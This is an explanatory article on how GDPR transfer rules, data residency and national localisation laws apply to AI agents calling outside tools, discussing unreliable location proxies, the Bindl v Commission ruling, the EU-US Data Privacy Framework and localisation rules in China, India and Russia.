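# How jurisdiction and data residency rules are applied to AI agents, and where location, nationality and data-origin tests go wrong

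## Why agents need stand-ins for legal facts

Many laws restrict where personal and other sensitive data may go and who may receive them. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the GDPR's Chapter V as permitting transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA) on three grounds: an official decision that the destination country protects data adequately, safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or a listed exception. Other laws require certain data to stay in the country, or bar certain foreign owners from receiving them.

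Companies now give AI agents work that involves data covered by jurisdiction and residency rules, and the agents look things up, send messages and make bookings through outside services. How the rules apply depends on facts that an agent's software can't directly observe, such as which country a customer is in, where a distant company processes a file, and which governments have power over that company. The software instead uses signals it can read as stand-ins for these facts, such as an IP address, the ending of a domain name, a cloud account setting or the country on an invoice. These signals sometimes give the wrong answer.

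### From one request to a chain of recipients

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. A model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand (Rafael Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An agent does these things itself through tool calls. Each call is one request to a program or outside service, with data in its arguments (the named values that the service needs). In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call to "get_weather" has one argument, the location New York, and the reply gives the temperature and sky conditions.

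The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and by July 2026 the project was reporting close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads include automated installations, so the figure overstates the number of people using the kits, but the standard is clearly in wide use. The application that runs the agent, called the "host", opens a separate connection to each "server", a program that offers one or more tools. A server may run on the user's own computer or on a company's machines anywhere in the world.

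When an employee asks an agent to find a hotel in Lyon, the message goes to the application that runs the agent. The application forwards it to the model provider, the company whose computers run the language model, along with whatever the model needs to plan the task, such as the employee's calendar entry, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a tool call with the employee's name and dates in the arguments, and the application sends it to a hotel-booking service. The booking service passes the details on to its own suppliers, perhaps a payment processor and a firm that handles its customer support. The service's reply goes back to the application, which forwards it to the model provider so that the model can choose the next step. Each transfer of data from one system or party to another is called a hop.

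The employee sees only the start and end of the agent's task. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes tool calls as "partial outputs" to the outside world and warns that both the user and the organisation legally responsible for the data may not notice them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports on agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The older rules-based system had kept customers' financial data internal, but the agents also sent the data through a document store and a model endpoint. The paper found the model endpoint the hardest step to constrain, because it accepts whatever the agent sends and is often run by a third party, frequently in a different jurisdiction. It is even harder to see where data goes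 beyond the tool, because the MCP rules for tools don't require a booking service to name its suppliers.

### Residency, localisation, transfer and jurisdiction

Four notions describe where data are and who has power over them, and everyday usage runs them together.

- **Data residency** is a commitment or requirement to store data, and sometimes also to process them, in a named place. A cloud provider's contract can contain such a commitment where no statute demands it.
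- **Data localisation** is a legal requirement to keep certain data in the country. Some localisation laws forbid copies abroad, and others only require that one copy remain at home.
- **Transfer**, in EU law, means making personal data available to a separate recipient in a country outside the EEA. The GDPR does not define the word, so the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities set out three cumulative criteria for it in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023).
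- **Jurisdiction** is a state's legal power over a person, a company or a piece of data. It need not follow the place where the data sit.

Official texts add to the confusion. *Data Sovereignty and Data Localization* (2023), an annex from Sri Lanka's government technology agency, ICTA, gives "Data Residency" as another name for localisation. The OECD's *A Preliminary Mapping of Data Localisation Measures* (2022) finds no single or official definition of localisation and uses a narrow one, an explicit requirement to store or process data on domestic territory. The OECD notes elsewhere that some writers also count restrictions on cross-border flows, since these can lead to more local storage.

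These distinctions matter because the same records can comply with one rule and breach another. Suppose a clinic in Lyon keeps patient files with a cloud provider whose contract promises storage in Germany, and the provider stores them in Frankfurt. The provider has met its residency commitment, but storing the files there would breach a localisation law that required storage in France. If a separate contractor in India opens one of the files on a screen, EU law may treat that as a transfer, even though the stored copy has not moved. If a US company controls the cloud provider, US authorities may be able to demand the files through that company, whether or not the contractor opened them.

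EU case law connects data transfers to jurisdiction. In *Schrems I* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The court held that American surveillance law permitted access beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. In *Schrems II* (2020), it struck down the successor arrangement, Privacy Shield, on the same grounds. It also held that an exporter relying on standard contract clauses must assess whether the destination's law undermines them. A company that sends data abroad therefore has to know both the destination country and what the authorities there can do to the recipient. Software that makes the decision on the company's behalf needs the same information.

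### Proxies, false passes and false blocks

A proxy is an observable signal that software uses in place of the fact a rule depends on. For example, film studios license their work country by country, so a streaming service has to determine which country a viewer is in. It has no direct way to check this, so it looks up the request's internet address (IP address) in a database and uses the country listed there as a proxy for the viewer's actual country.

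Suppose a service may show a film only in the United States. A viewer in Hamburg can still watch it by using a virtual private network (VPN) that routes her traffic through a machine in New Jersey. This is a false pass, because the proxy for location allows something that the rule forbids. A false block occurs when the proxy stops something that the rule allows, as when the service refuses to play the film for a subscriber in Chicago whose office laptop sends all its traffic through the company's network in London.

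The database was right about both addresses, since one does belong to a machine in New Jersey and the other to a network in London. The error was to treat the address's location as the person's. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), an account of a December 2025 meeting of internet engineers, lists four things that the "location" of an address can mean: where the user is, where traffic leaves a network, where the equipment stands, or the legal jurisdiction attached to the network. Network operators publish these locations in files that don't indicate which meaning applies.

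Making a stand-in test stricter usually reduces false passes but increases false blocks. If a US-only streaming service refuses every known VPN address, it will stop a viewer in Hamburg from appearing to be in the US, but it will also stop Americans at home who use a VPN for privacy. For a film, the stakes are a licence fee and an annoyed customer. The two errors differ more with personal data, because someone can finish a wrongly blocked task by hand, but no later correction can reliably undo sending a person's file to a recipient who should not have it.

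### A booking in Munich

A travel firm in Munich runs an agent that books and changes trips. One customer, a Brazilian citizen who lives in Munich, is visiting Japan. She connects through a VPN and asks the agent to add a night at an inn that takes bookings only in Japanese. The agent sends her file, with her name, passport number and itinerary, to a translation tool. The tool's web address ends in .eu, but a US company owns it and uses a supplier in India for part of the work.

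The request raises at least four questions: where she is, whose law protects her, where the file goes, and which governments can order someone to hand it over. The firm's software can read several signals that seem relevant to these questions.

| Signal | What it gives in this case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IP address of her connection | The country of the VPN's exit, which she may have picked from a menu | That she is in Japan, and that she lives in Munich |
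| Billing country | Germany | Where she is today, and where the file goes |
| Nationality in her file | Brazil | Where she lives, and which country's law governs the firm |
| The tool's .eu address | A name registered under the EU's domain | Where the servers stand, who owns the tool, who supplies it |
| A region setting of "EU" on the tool, if it offers one | Storage in the EU | Access from India, and the powers of US authorities over the owner |

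These signals are all accurate, but each establishes a narrower fact than the one the law depends on. Her passport shows that she is Brazilian, for example, but the GDPR covers the firm's handling of her file regardless of her citizenship or her trip, because the firm operates from Munich.

Checking several signals against each other helps less than one might expect. If a user in India chooses a German exit for her VPN, her IP address, billing country, .eu domain and region setting all point to the EU. A system that treats this agreement as confirmation would clear the file, which would still reach India.

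Tools could declare the missing facts themselves, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for the operator's country, its owner or the place of processing. Under the MCP specification, a tool's definition holds a name, a title, a description, icons, the format of the inputs and outputs, and optional notes on the tool's behaviour. One example tool for running database queries takes a "region" argument, but its author chose to add it, and it controls only where the query runs. An operator could write "we process data in the EU" in the description, but that would be only the operator's word, and under the specification applications are to distrust even the official behaviour notes unless they come from a trusted server. The travel firm still has to know where the data goes, because the AEPD says that an organisation whose agents cause additional transfers has to identify the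 destination country in its records, and that without the proper guarantees it should consider redesigning the agent or choosing another.

### What agents change

Much of this predates AI. The AEPD uses travel booking to warn against a "technological fog" around agents. It argues that an office assistant, an outside travel agency and an agent would all use the same data and contact the same services, so the same data protection analysis applies to all three. The legal questions are indeed the same, but who knows the answers, and when, is different. An office assistant who uses a translation bureau has generally picked it beforehand, and the firm can look up the contract. In ordinary software, a developer chooses the translation service while writing the program, and a lawyer can check that one recipient before release.

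An agent chooses the recipient of data at the moment of use. MCP tools are "model-controlled" by design: the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the request, and the list of tools that a server offers may change over time. The standard recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, but a confirmation screen built from the tool's definition and arguments would show the customer's details and the tool's name, not that the recipient is in India. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the impact assessments that European law requires for risky uses of personal data. These assume that an organisation can specify beforehand which data it will process and why, and agents make that hard.

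A single request can also set off many tool calls. Lancaster University professor Keivan Navaie, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, imagines a user who asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The agent consults a map service, uploads the doctor's last message to an outside summariser, sends an Italian phrase to a translation service outside the EEA and engages a scheduling plugin. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 to 20 tool calls per request. Small error rates add up over that many calls. If a location check were wrong once in 50 calls, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 calls would be about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). Real errors cluster, because repeated calls to the same tool repeat the same mistake, so fewer tasks go wrong, but a task that does may go wrong at every call.

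Tool calls often include more data than the tool needs. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and found that 81–88% of the tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private detail. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced this to 36–76%. Newer models may do better or worse. The Munich agent made the same mistake in a way that matters for transfer rules, because it sent the tool a passport number when the inn needed only one translated sentence.

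Data from different sources also mix in the model's working text, the running record of everything it has read and written during the task. The Model Context Protocol keeps servers apart, so the translation tool cannot read the booking system or the rest of the conversation. But the host combines material from all of them for the model, which then writes the arguments of the next call. When the Munich agent writes its message to the inn, the working text may hold the customer's request from Japan, the firm's German booking record and an airline's reply. One sentence can draw on all three without marking where each part came from. Data can also stay mixed after the task ends. The AEPD points out that when several activities share one model service, its logs collect the prompts from all of them, including details about people who had nothing to do with the request.

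## What EU law counts as a cross-border transfer

When an agent sends part of a customer's file to an outside tool, the firm that runs the agent has to know whether this counts as a transfer. A transfer needs one of the grounds in Chapter V of the GDPR before the data leave. If there is no transfer, only the GDPR's general duties apply. The answer depends on who the sender and the recipient are and where the recipient is based, and much less on where the data are stored or which route they take. This makes the test hard for software to apply, because software can read a storage setting far more easily than it can identify a company.

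### Three conditions

Under the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, the EDPB, a transfer takes place when three conditions hold together:

1. The party that sends the data (the exporter) is subject to the GDPR for that particular use of them.
2. The exporter sends the data to a different party (the importer), or makes them available to it in some other way. Both parties must be controllers, meaning organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, or processors, meaning companies that handle data on a controller's behalf.
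3. The importer is in a country outside the EEA, or is an international organisation. It makes no difference whether the GDPR also applies to the importer.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the authorities that impose the fines wrote them.

A company outside Europe, such as a Texas clothing shop that sells to people in Italy, can be an exporter, because the GDPR also covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A transfer can also happen without the importer receiving a file. The Board's examples of making data available include creating an account, granting rights on an existing account, accepting a request for remote access and handing over the password to a file. On that reading, an agent that gives an outside tool a login to the firm's mailbox has made the mailbox available, even if the tool opens only one message.

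The conditions concern the parties involved, not the physical route of the data, so data can leave the EEA without a transfer, and a transfer can occur even when no data crosses the EEA's border. The cases below are the Board's examples.

| Situation | Do the data leave the EEA? | Is it a transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of a Polish company opens its database from a laptop on a business trip abroad | Yes | No. He is part of the company, so there is no second party |
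| A support company abroad views customer records stored in the EU | Only as an image on a screen | Yes |
| A woman in Rome types her address into the website of a foreign shop | Yes | No. She is neither a controller nor a processor |
| That shop, which targets EU customers, passes her order to a processor outside the EEA, perhaps in its own country | They already have | Yes |
| A processor in the EU returns data to its client outside the EEA | Yes | Yes, even if none of the people concerned live in the EU |
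| A Danish company uses the EU subsidiary of a foreign group, which keeps the data in the EU and closed to its parent | No | No, unless the subsidiary later hands them to a foreign authority |

A location check gives the wrong result for a travelling employee. In the Board's example, George logs in from abroad to finish a memo. Chapter V does not apply to him, but a system that blocks foreign IP addresses would stop him. Blocking him may still be sensible for security reasons. The Board points out that a company remains responsible for data its staff open abroad, that the local authorities may have excessive powers of access, and that a company may decide to keep its laptops out of certain countries. The company can make that decision without contract clauses or an official finding about the country. If George sends the memo to a consultancy he met on the trip, however, his employer has made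 a transfer.

Remote viewing produces the opposite error. When a support company outside the EEA views a customer's record, the storage setting still reads "EU", so a check of that setting would find nothing unusual. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China, although it is reconsidering the ban that came with the fine, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

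In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice found no transfer when a person put information about others on a web page stored with a hosting provider in the EU, even though anyone in the world could read it. The Board cites the case as one of the few rulings on the question, but the court was applying the GDPR's predecessor, so it would be unwise to rely on it when deciding what an agent may publish.

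### When the agent picks the recipient

None of the Board's twelve examples involves an agent, but they still settle some questions about agents. Exporters and importers must be controllers or processors, which are people or organisations. An agent is software, so it cannot be an exporter or importer. When it sends data to another company, whoever runs it is making the disclosure. Similarly, George's employer is the exporter even though no manager chose the consultancy. The AEPD's comparison of agents with office assistants also supports this reading.

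Unlike an agent, George does his thinking inside the company. An agent's working text goes to a model provider, usually a separate company acting as a processor. If that provider is outside the EEA, the first transfer takes place before the agent has chosen any tool.

Who runs the agent can change the legal result for an identical booking. In an example from the European Data Protection Board, Maria, who lives in Italy, books a hotel room in New York. If she fills in the form on the hotel's own website, there is no transfer, and the GDPR does not apply to the hotel because it does not target people in the EEA. If she books through an online travel agency in the EEA, the agency makes a transfer when it passes her details to the hotel, and it needs a ground under Chapter V. If the travel agency uses an agent to make the booking, the result is clearly the same, because the agency is a controller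 however it automates its work. An agent that runs on Maria's own computer, under her own login, looks more like Maria filling in the form herself.

A consumer assistant that a company hosts for millions of people falls between these cases. The user asks for a room, and the company's software finds the hotel, fills in the form and sends it. The Board does not discuss this case, but a footnote on cookies gives a hint. It treats data that a visitor's browser discloses through cookies as transmitted by the website's operator, not the visitor. By analogy, the company whose software sends the booking would be the exporter, even though the user requested it. The hotel receives the same name and dates in every case, so it cannot tell the cases apart.

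Longer chains involve more exporters. In another of the Board's examples, a German company engages a French processor, which hands part of the work to a sub-processor outside the EEA. The French company is the exporter, acting on the German company's behalf, and the German company could also be liable. The Munich travel firm's translation tool, which uses a supplier in India, has a similar structure. If the company that contracts with the travel firm is in the EU, it makes a transfer as a processor when it forwards the text to India. If that company is in the US, the travel firm makes a transfer to the US, and sending the text on to India is an onward transfer, which Chapter V also covers. Either way, the transfer to India needs a legal ground. The GDPR also requires a processor to act on the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers, and a firm is unlikely to have documented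 any for a tool its agent has only just found.

A tool's replies to an agent can also be transfers. The European Data Protection Board holds that an EU processor with a client abroad exports data when it sends the client's records back. A payroll tool hosted in Ireland that answers a query from an agent in Chicago would therefore be exporting payroll data, even if every employee on the payroll lives in Illinois. A check limited to what the agent sends out, or to whether the people in the file are European, would miss this transfer.

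### Lawful routes, and which can be ready in advance

For an agent, the practical difference between Chapter V's three kinds of ground is that one applies to a country, one to a pair of contracting parties and one to a particular situation.

In an adequacy decision, the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, and exporters may then send data there without further safeguards. Japan has had such a decision for its businesses since 2019, so the Munich firm can send a customer's name and dates to the Japanese inn on that basis alone. India has no adequacy decision. The US decision covers only companies that have certified that they follow a set of privacy principles, and the US Department of Commerce publishes a list of these companies.

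A firm can load all of this into its software before the agent starts work, which makes adequacy the easiest route to automate. The software still has to know which legal entity will receive the data, because a rule that allows all transfers to the United States would wrongly approve transfers to any US company that has not certified.

Without an adequacy decision, the exporter must provide safeguards. Large groups can adopt binding corporate rules for transfers among their own companies, and the law also recognises codes of conduct, certification and arrangements between public authorities. Most companies use the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a fixed text of June 2021 that exporter and importer sign, with annexes describing the data, the purpose and the security measures. *Schrems II* requires an assessment of whether authorities in the destination country can override the clauses.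 If they can, the exporter must add protection, such as encryption with keys kept in Europe, or not send the data.

Standard contractual clauses can be in place before an agent runs, but only for recipients that someone has already identified. An optional clause lets a new party join an existing contract, but the newcomer has to complete the annexes and sign, and the existing parties have to agree. Many online services include the clauses in their terms, so a customer accepts them by opening an account. An agent could perhaps accept those terms by itself, but then nobody would have assessed the destination, which is the part the Court of Justice cared about.

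The clauses also have a gap, because the Commission wrote the 2021 text for importers whose own handling of the data falls outside the GDPR. A foreign tool operator that sells to European consumers may be directly subject to the GDPR. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was developing a separate set of clauses for such importers. The EDPB wanted that set to focus on problems the GDPR cannot fix by itself, such as foreign government access and the difficulty of enforcing a judgment abroad.

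Article 49 of the GDPR lists the remaining grounds, which are exceptions for specific situations. A transfer may go ahead if the person has explicitly consented after learning of the risks, if it is necessary for a contract with that person or in her interest, or in a few other cases, such as legal claims and medical emergencies. Booking a hotel abroad is the standard example of a transfer necessary for a contract. An agent that books a room at an inn in a country without an adequacy decision can rely on the contract exception to send the guest's name and the date.

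The exception is much harder to apply to a passport number sent to a translation tool, because the booking does not need the number translated and another tool could do the translation inside the EEA. Consent requires the person to agree to the proposed transfer knowing its risks, so a box ticked at registration to cover whatever tools the agent may later find would not be enough.

When an agent is free to choose recipients, each of the three grounds for transfer has a different weakness. The adequacy list already exists, but using it depends on identifying the company. The clauses exist only for known companies, and the exceptions need a judgement about the particular data and purpose. A firm that wants to stay within the law can limit the agent to recipients for which someone has recorded a ground. The agent then cannot use a tool it has just discovered, and that ability is much of the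 appeal of agents.

### Bindl v Commission

Courts rarely examine real network traffic closely, but the EU General Court did in *Bindl v Commission*, where a man from Munich sued the European Commission over connections that his browser had made. The *Judgment of the Court* (2025), issued on 8 January, is based on Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions. Judges are to interpret the matching provisions of the two laws in the same way.

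The court's test resembles the Board's. It requires that an institution subject to the regulation make personal data available to a recipient based outside the EEA. The one difference in wording is that the court uses "recipient", which is broader than the Board's "controller or processor".

Thomas Bindl visited the Commission's website for the Conference on the Future of Europe and noticed that his browser was also contacting third-party companies. In November 2021 he asked the Commission where his data went, and it answered that none had gone to recipients outside the EU. He asked again in April 2022 and sued the Commission on 9 June 2022, claiming €400 for unlawful transfers and €800 for its handling of his requests.

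The website ran on Amazon CloudFront, a content delivery network, which serves a site's pages from many servers around the world and directs each visitor to the one that responds fastest, usually the nearest. The Commission had bought the service from an Amazon subsidiary in Luxembourg. The contract required the subsidiary to be able to keep data in the EEA, both in storage and in transit. But the Commission had selected the geographic option "North America (United States, Mexico, Canada), Europe and Israel" for the site. Visitors from the EU reached servers outside the EU only in rare cases.

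Bindl's first complaint concerned a visit on 30 March 2022, when his browser sent his IP address and details of his device to a CloudFront server, which he said was in Seattle. The court found that the server's address had belonged at the time to a machine in Munich, owned by a German company in Amazon's network, so his data had stayed within the city. The judgment does not record how he arrived at Seattle. Amazon has its headquarters there, and a lookup that returns the location of an IP address's registered owner can produce that kind of result.

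Bindl also argued that US authorities could demand the data through the Luxembourg company, wherever the server was, because the company belonged to a US group. The court accepted that handing data to a foreign authority would be a transfer, but said the mere risk of access was not. Bindl had not shown, or even alleged, that any authority had asked for the data. The court also said *Schrems II* did not help him, because that case concerned data sent to the United States, not data that US-owned subsidiaries process in Europe.

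The EDPB had reached the same result in its example of the Danish company, but it added a duty for the company to assess, before hiring the subsidiary, whether foreign law might prevent the subsidiary from keeping its promises. A firm can therefore breach the GDPR by choosing an unreliable processor, even if it makes no transfer. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the court's approach has been criticised for raising difficult questions of proof and for departing from regulators and courts that gave more weight to risk. The criticism about proof is strong, because a website visitor ordinarily has no way to find out that an intelligence agency has asked Amazon for his data.

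On 8 June 2022, the day before he sued, Bindl visited the site several times from Munich. He reached servers in Munich (07:13), London (11:13), Hillsboro, Oregon (12:56), Newark, New Jersey (13:05) and Frankfurt (19:12). Each server received his IP address, so his data did go to the United States.

In Bindl v Commission, Bindl blamed the way CloudFront works for the transfer of his data to the United States, while the Commission argued that he had caused it himself. The court noted that he could not have crossed the United States in the nine minutes between his connections. The site had received 4,548 requests that day from 18 IP addresses, and only his had connected to servers outside the EU. Nobody had alleged a fault in the network. The court concluded that he had changed his apparent location and that CloudFront had, as designed, sent him to the server nearest that location. His claim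 failed on causation because, although the Commission's choice of CloudFront was a necessary condition of the transfer, his own conduct was the direct cause of the harm he alleged.

The court added that it could not treat him like a user who had really travelled to the United States. It did not say what such a user could claim, so the question remains open for the Munich firm's customer in Japan. The question also matters for agents. If an agent runs on a cloud machine in Oregon and opens a European website for a user in Munich, a delivery network will probably serve the site from a machine near Oregon. Nobody has disguised anything in that case, and the firm chose where the agent runs.

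**The Facebook button.** Bindl won on his third complaint. On 30 March 2022 he registered for an event on the site through EU Login, the Commission's login service, and clicked "Sign in with Facebook", one of several sign-in options. The link contained an EU Login identifier that was the same for every user, a return address, a list of the details Facebook should send back and a random security code, but no personal data about him. When he clicked it, his browser contacted Facebook and necessarily disclosed his IP address.

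The Commission argued that the visitor had chosen to sign in with Facebook and could have signed in another way. The court held that by displaying the link, the Commission had "created the conditions for the transmission of his IP address to Facebook" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor*, 2025). This was a transfer because the data went to Meta Platforms, a company based in the United States. The court made no finding about where the receiving server was. No adequacy decision for the United States was in force at the time, and the Commission had no standard clauses with Meta, only Facebook's general terms.

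The court awarded Bindl the €400 for the harm of being unsure what would happen to his IP address, and he did not have to show that the harm was serious. The sum is small for one visitor, but a site with a million visitors could face many such claims, and Taylor Wessing warns that the risk is higher in countries that allow class actions.

Taylor Wessing also finds the court's treatment of Bindl's own actions inconsistent, since his conduct in June broke the chain of causation but his click in March did not. Perhaps the difference is that in March he used the page as the Commission had built it, while in June he gave the network a false location. If so, a company that offers its users an agent with a menu of connected tools is in a position closer to the Commission's in March. The user may pick the tool, but the company chose to offer it, and a call sends the tool at least the arguments and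 usually an IP address. The court did not consider whether the Commission and Meta shared responsibility for the login, which would be the next question for any company offering such a menu.

Both sides appealed. According to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl* (2025), Bindl's grounds concern his right to have the transfers annulled and the Commission's answers to his requests. He does not challenge the finding that mere risk is not a transfer. The Commission challenges the core of the Facebook ruling. *Misapplied GDPR rules are focus of EU Commission's appeal to top court* (Tar, 2025) reports that the Commission accuses the General Court of misapplying both the tests for a transfer and the requirement of harm. The Court of Justice joined the two appeals and let Meta's Irish company support the Commission because the outcome could affect the legality of Meta's own transfers, according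 to MLex's *Meta can support EU Commission in joined appeals over data transfers* (2025). As far as is publicly known, the court has not yet ruled.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

Meta received Bindl's IP address after Privacy Shield was invalidated in 2020 and before the Commission adopted its successor, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. A US company certified under the framework can now receive such data without standard contractual clauses. Many of the model providers and tools that agents call are American, so the legal ground for those calls often depends on the framework.

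Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision on the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework. According to JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the court dismissed his challenge on 3 September 2025 and upheld the decision. The court judged the decision by the facts when it was adopted in 2023, under the Biden administration, and this part of its reasoning has since become more important. According to the blog EU Law Analysis (2025), the Commission could itself suspend or repeal the decision if US protection later declines.

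Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, which concern the Data Protection Review Court and the bulk collection of data by US intelligence agencies. The Review Court hears Europeans' complaints about US surveillance. Latombe disputes that its judges are secure enough in their posts to be independent, and he argues that a body created by the executive is not a tribunal established by law. On bulk collection, the General Court thought it sufficient that a court could review the collection afterwards. Latombe argues that an independent authority must approve it beforehand, and he objects that the president can add new purposes for it in secret. Grande's *Microsoft Joins Fight To Preserve EU-US Data Transfer Pact* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had obtained permission to support the Commission in the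 case.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the law may not shield the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from the president's control. The FTC enforces the framework's promises against most US companies. The privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the cases that ended both earlier arrangements, responded the same day with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. It argues that the EU treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection, that an adequate country must offer the equivalent, and that the Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way. LawFuel's *US Supreme Court FTC Ruling Raises Fresh Threat to EU–US Data Transfers* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny of the framework's legal foundations.

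The argument is serious, but noyb overstates it in claiming that the framework "has just collapsed". An adequacy decision stays in force until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it, and a certified company can rely on it until then. The FTC's loss of independence would also be hard to raise in the pending appeal, because Latombe's grounds do not concern the FTC. If the Court of Justice also judges the decision by the facts of 2023, it will not take a ruling from 2026 into account. The ruling puts more direct pressure on the Commission, which must monitor the countries it has found adequate and act when their protection weakens.

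noyb makes a second point that fits the appeal better. The Review Court sits inside the US Department of Justice, and its independence rests on an executive order that the president can change at any moment. That is close to what Latombe argues about the security of its judges.

Companies that rely on the framework can also sign standard contractual clauses in case it is invalidated. Whether the clauses would still work depends on the reason. If it were the FTC's loss of independence, the clauses would probably survive, because they make the importer submit to a European regulator. If it were US surveillance, companies would face the same problem in the assessment that must accompany the clauses. In *Schrems II* the Court of Justice gave companies no transition period, so an agent whose rules still permitted transfers to certified US companies would have started making unlawful transfers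 on the day of the judgment.

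## Where data are stored and processed

Residency promises and localisation laws depend on where the data are, whereas the EU's transfer test depends mostly on who receives them. One document can be in several places during a single task, and the region setting that cloud and AI providers offer usually covers only some of those places. A program can read that setting, but it usually can't determine every location from the setting alone.

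### The parts of residency

Suppose an employee of the Munich travel firm uploads a PDF of a customer's visa application to an AI assistant and asks for a summary. The file then goes through several kinds of handling, each with its own location.

- **Storage at rest.** The file and the conversation sit on a disk between uses. Most residency promises cover this, and some cover nothing else.
- **Inference.** The model reads the text and writes the summary, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Encryption on the disk and on the network doesn't normally extend to this step, because the chips need readable text.
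- **Other processing.** Ordinary servers check the login, extract the text from the PDF, look for related documents and decide which group of GPUs gets the request.
- **Logs and backups.** The provider keeps spare copies in case a disk fails, and often records prompts and answers to detect abuse. These copies can have a different location and a different lifetime from the original.
- **Remote access.** A support engineer in another country may open the file on a screen while the stored copy stays put.

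A promise to "host in the EU" usually covers only storage at rest. Using an agent creates more gaps in that coverage, because each outside tool has its own disks, logs and support staff.

### What localisation laws require

China, India and Russia all have laws that people describe as data localisation, but the laws regulate different parts of this chain.

China's Personal Information Protection Law obliges operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks, to store in China the personal information they collect there. The same duty falls on organisations that handle more personal information than a limit set by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Both groups may send copies abroad, but only after the regulator has assessed the export. For everyone else, the conditions depend on how many people's data the organisation has sent abroad since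 1 January of the current year. Under rules of March 2024:

- Below 100,000 people, with no sensitive information, the export needs no formal procedure.
- From 100,000 to a million people, or for sensitive information about fewer than 10,000, the exporter needs a standard contract filed with the regulator or a certificate. The rules on certificates took effect in January 2026.
- Above those numbers, the regulator must assess the export first.

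Some data exports are exempt, including those needed to book a flight or hotel for the person concerned. Separate rules govern "important data", which concerns national security and the economy.

An agent's software can't apply these thresholds from a single tool call, because it needs a count of distinct people across all the company's systems. A Shanghai retailer might send a customer's name to a translation tool in Singapore in March without any formality, then need a filed contract for an identical call in November because its running total has passed 100,000 people. The regulator's guidance also treats data as exported when someone abroad can query them on a server in China, so setting the agent's region to "China" doesn't rule out an export.

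Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment system operators to store their full transaction data only in India, with an exception for the foreign leg of a cross-border payment. Its later guidance allows processing abroad if the operator deletes the foreign copy and brings the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is shorter. In 2021 the bank barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from taking on new Indian customers for breaking the rule.

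This rule limits how long a foreign copy may exist, which a region setting does not affect. If an Indian payment company's agent used a model abroad to process a payment, the inference might comply, but a log of the prompt that the model provider kept abroad for 30 days would not.

By contrast, India's general data protection rules, published in November 2025, permit exports by default, subject to conditions the government may set on making data available to foreign states and bodies those states control. The government can also name categories of personal data that "significant data fiduciaries", organisations it designates for reasons such as the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle, must keep in the country, along with the traffic data about their movement. As published, these provisions take effect after eighteen months, in May 2027. A company can't configure its software to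 keep the restricted categories in India until the government names them.

Companies that collect personal data from Russian citizens must first record and store the data in a database in Russia. An amendment in force since July 2025 explicitly bans using foreign databases when collecting the data. A company may then keep copies abroad if it notifies the regulator and meets the separate export rules. Russia has blocked the professional network LinkedIn since 2016 for breaking the earlier version of the rule.

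The order in which data are stored matters for an agent. When a chat assistant asks a customer in Moscow for her phone number, the answer enters its working text, which a model provider abroad may hold before any Russian database records the number. Saving a copy in Moscow a second later may be too late. The rule also depends on citizenship, which companies seldom know. The Russian communications ministry has suggested that companies that don't check citizenship should apply the rule to all data they collect in Russia, so the regulator accepts location as a proxy for nationality.

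Storage duties also exist inside the EU. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU-Region für Claude*, argues that German firms usually cite the GDPR when they ask an AI provider to keep data in Europe, but that the German tax code is the stronger reason. The code lets firms keep electronic books in other EU countries but requires the tax office's permission to keep them outside the EU.

### OpenAI's region settings

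A company subject to any of these rules will look for a region setting, and OpenAI has two for the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, "data residency" determines where OpenAI stores customer content, meaning prompts, files and outputs. "Inference residency" also keeps the model's GPU work on that content in the region. Administrators can see both as separate fields on the workspace's settings page.

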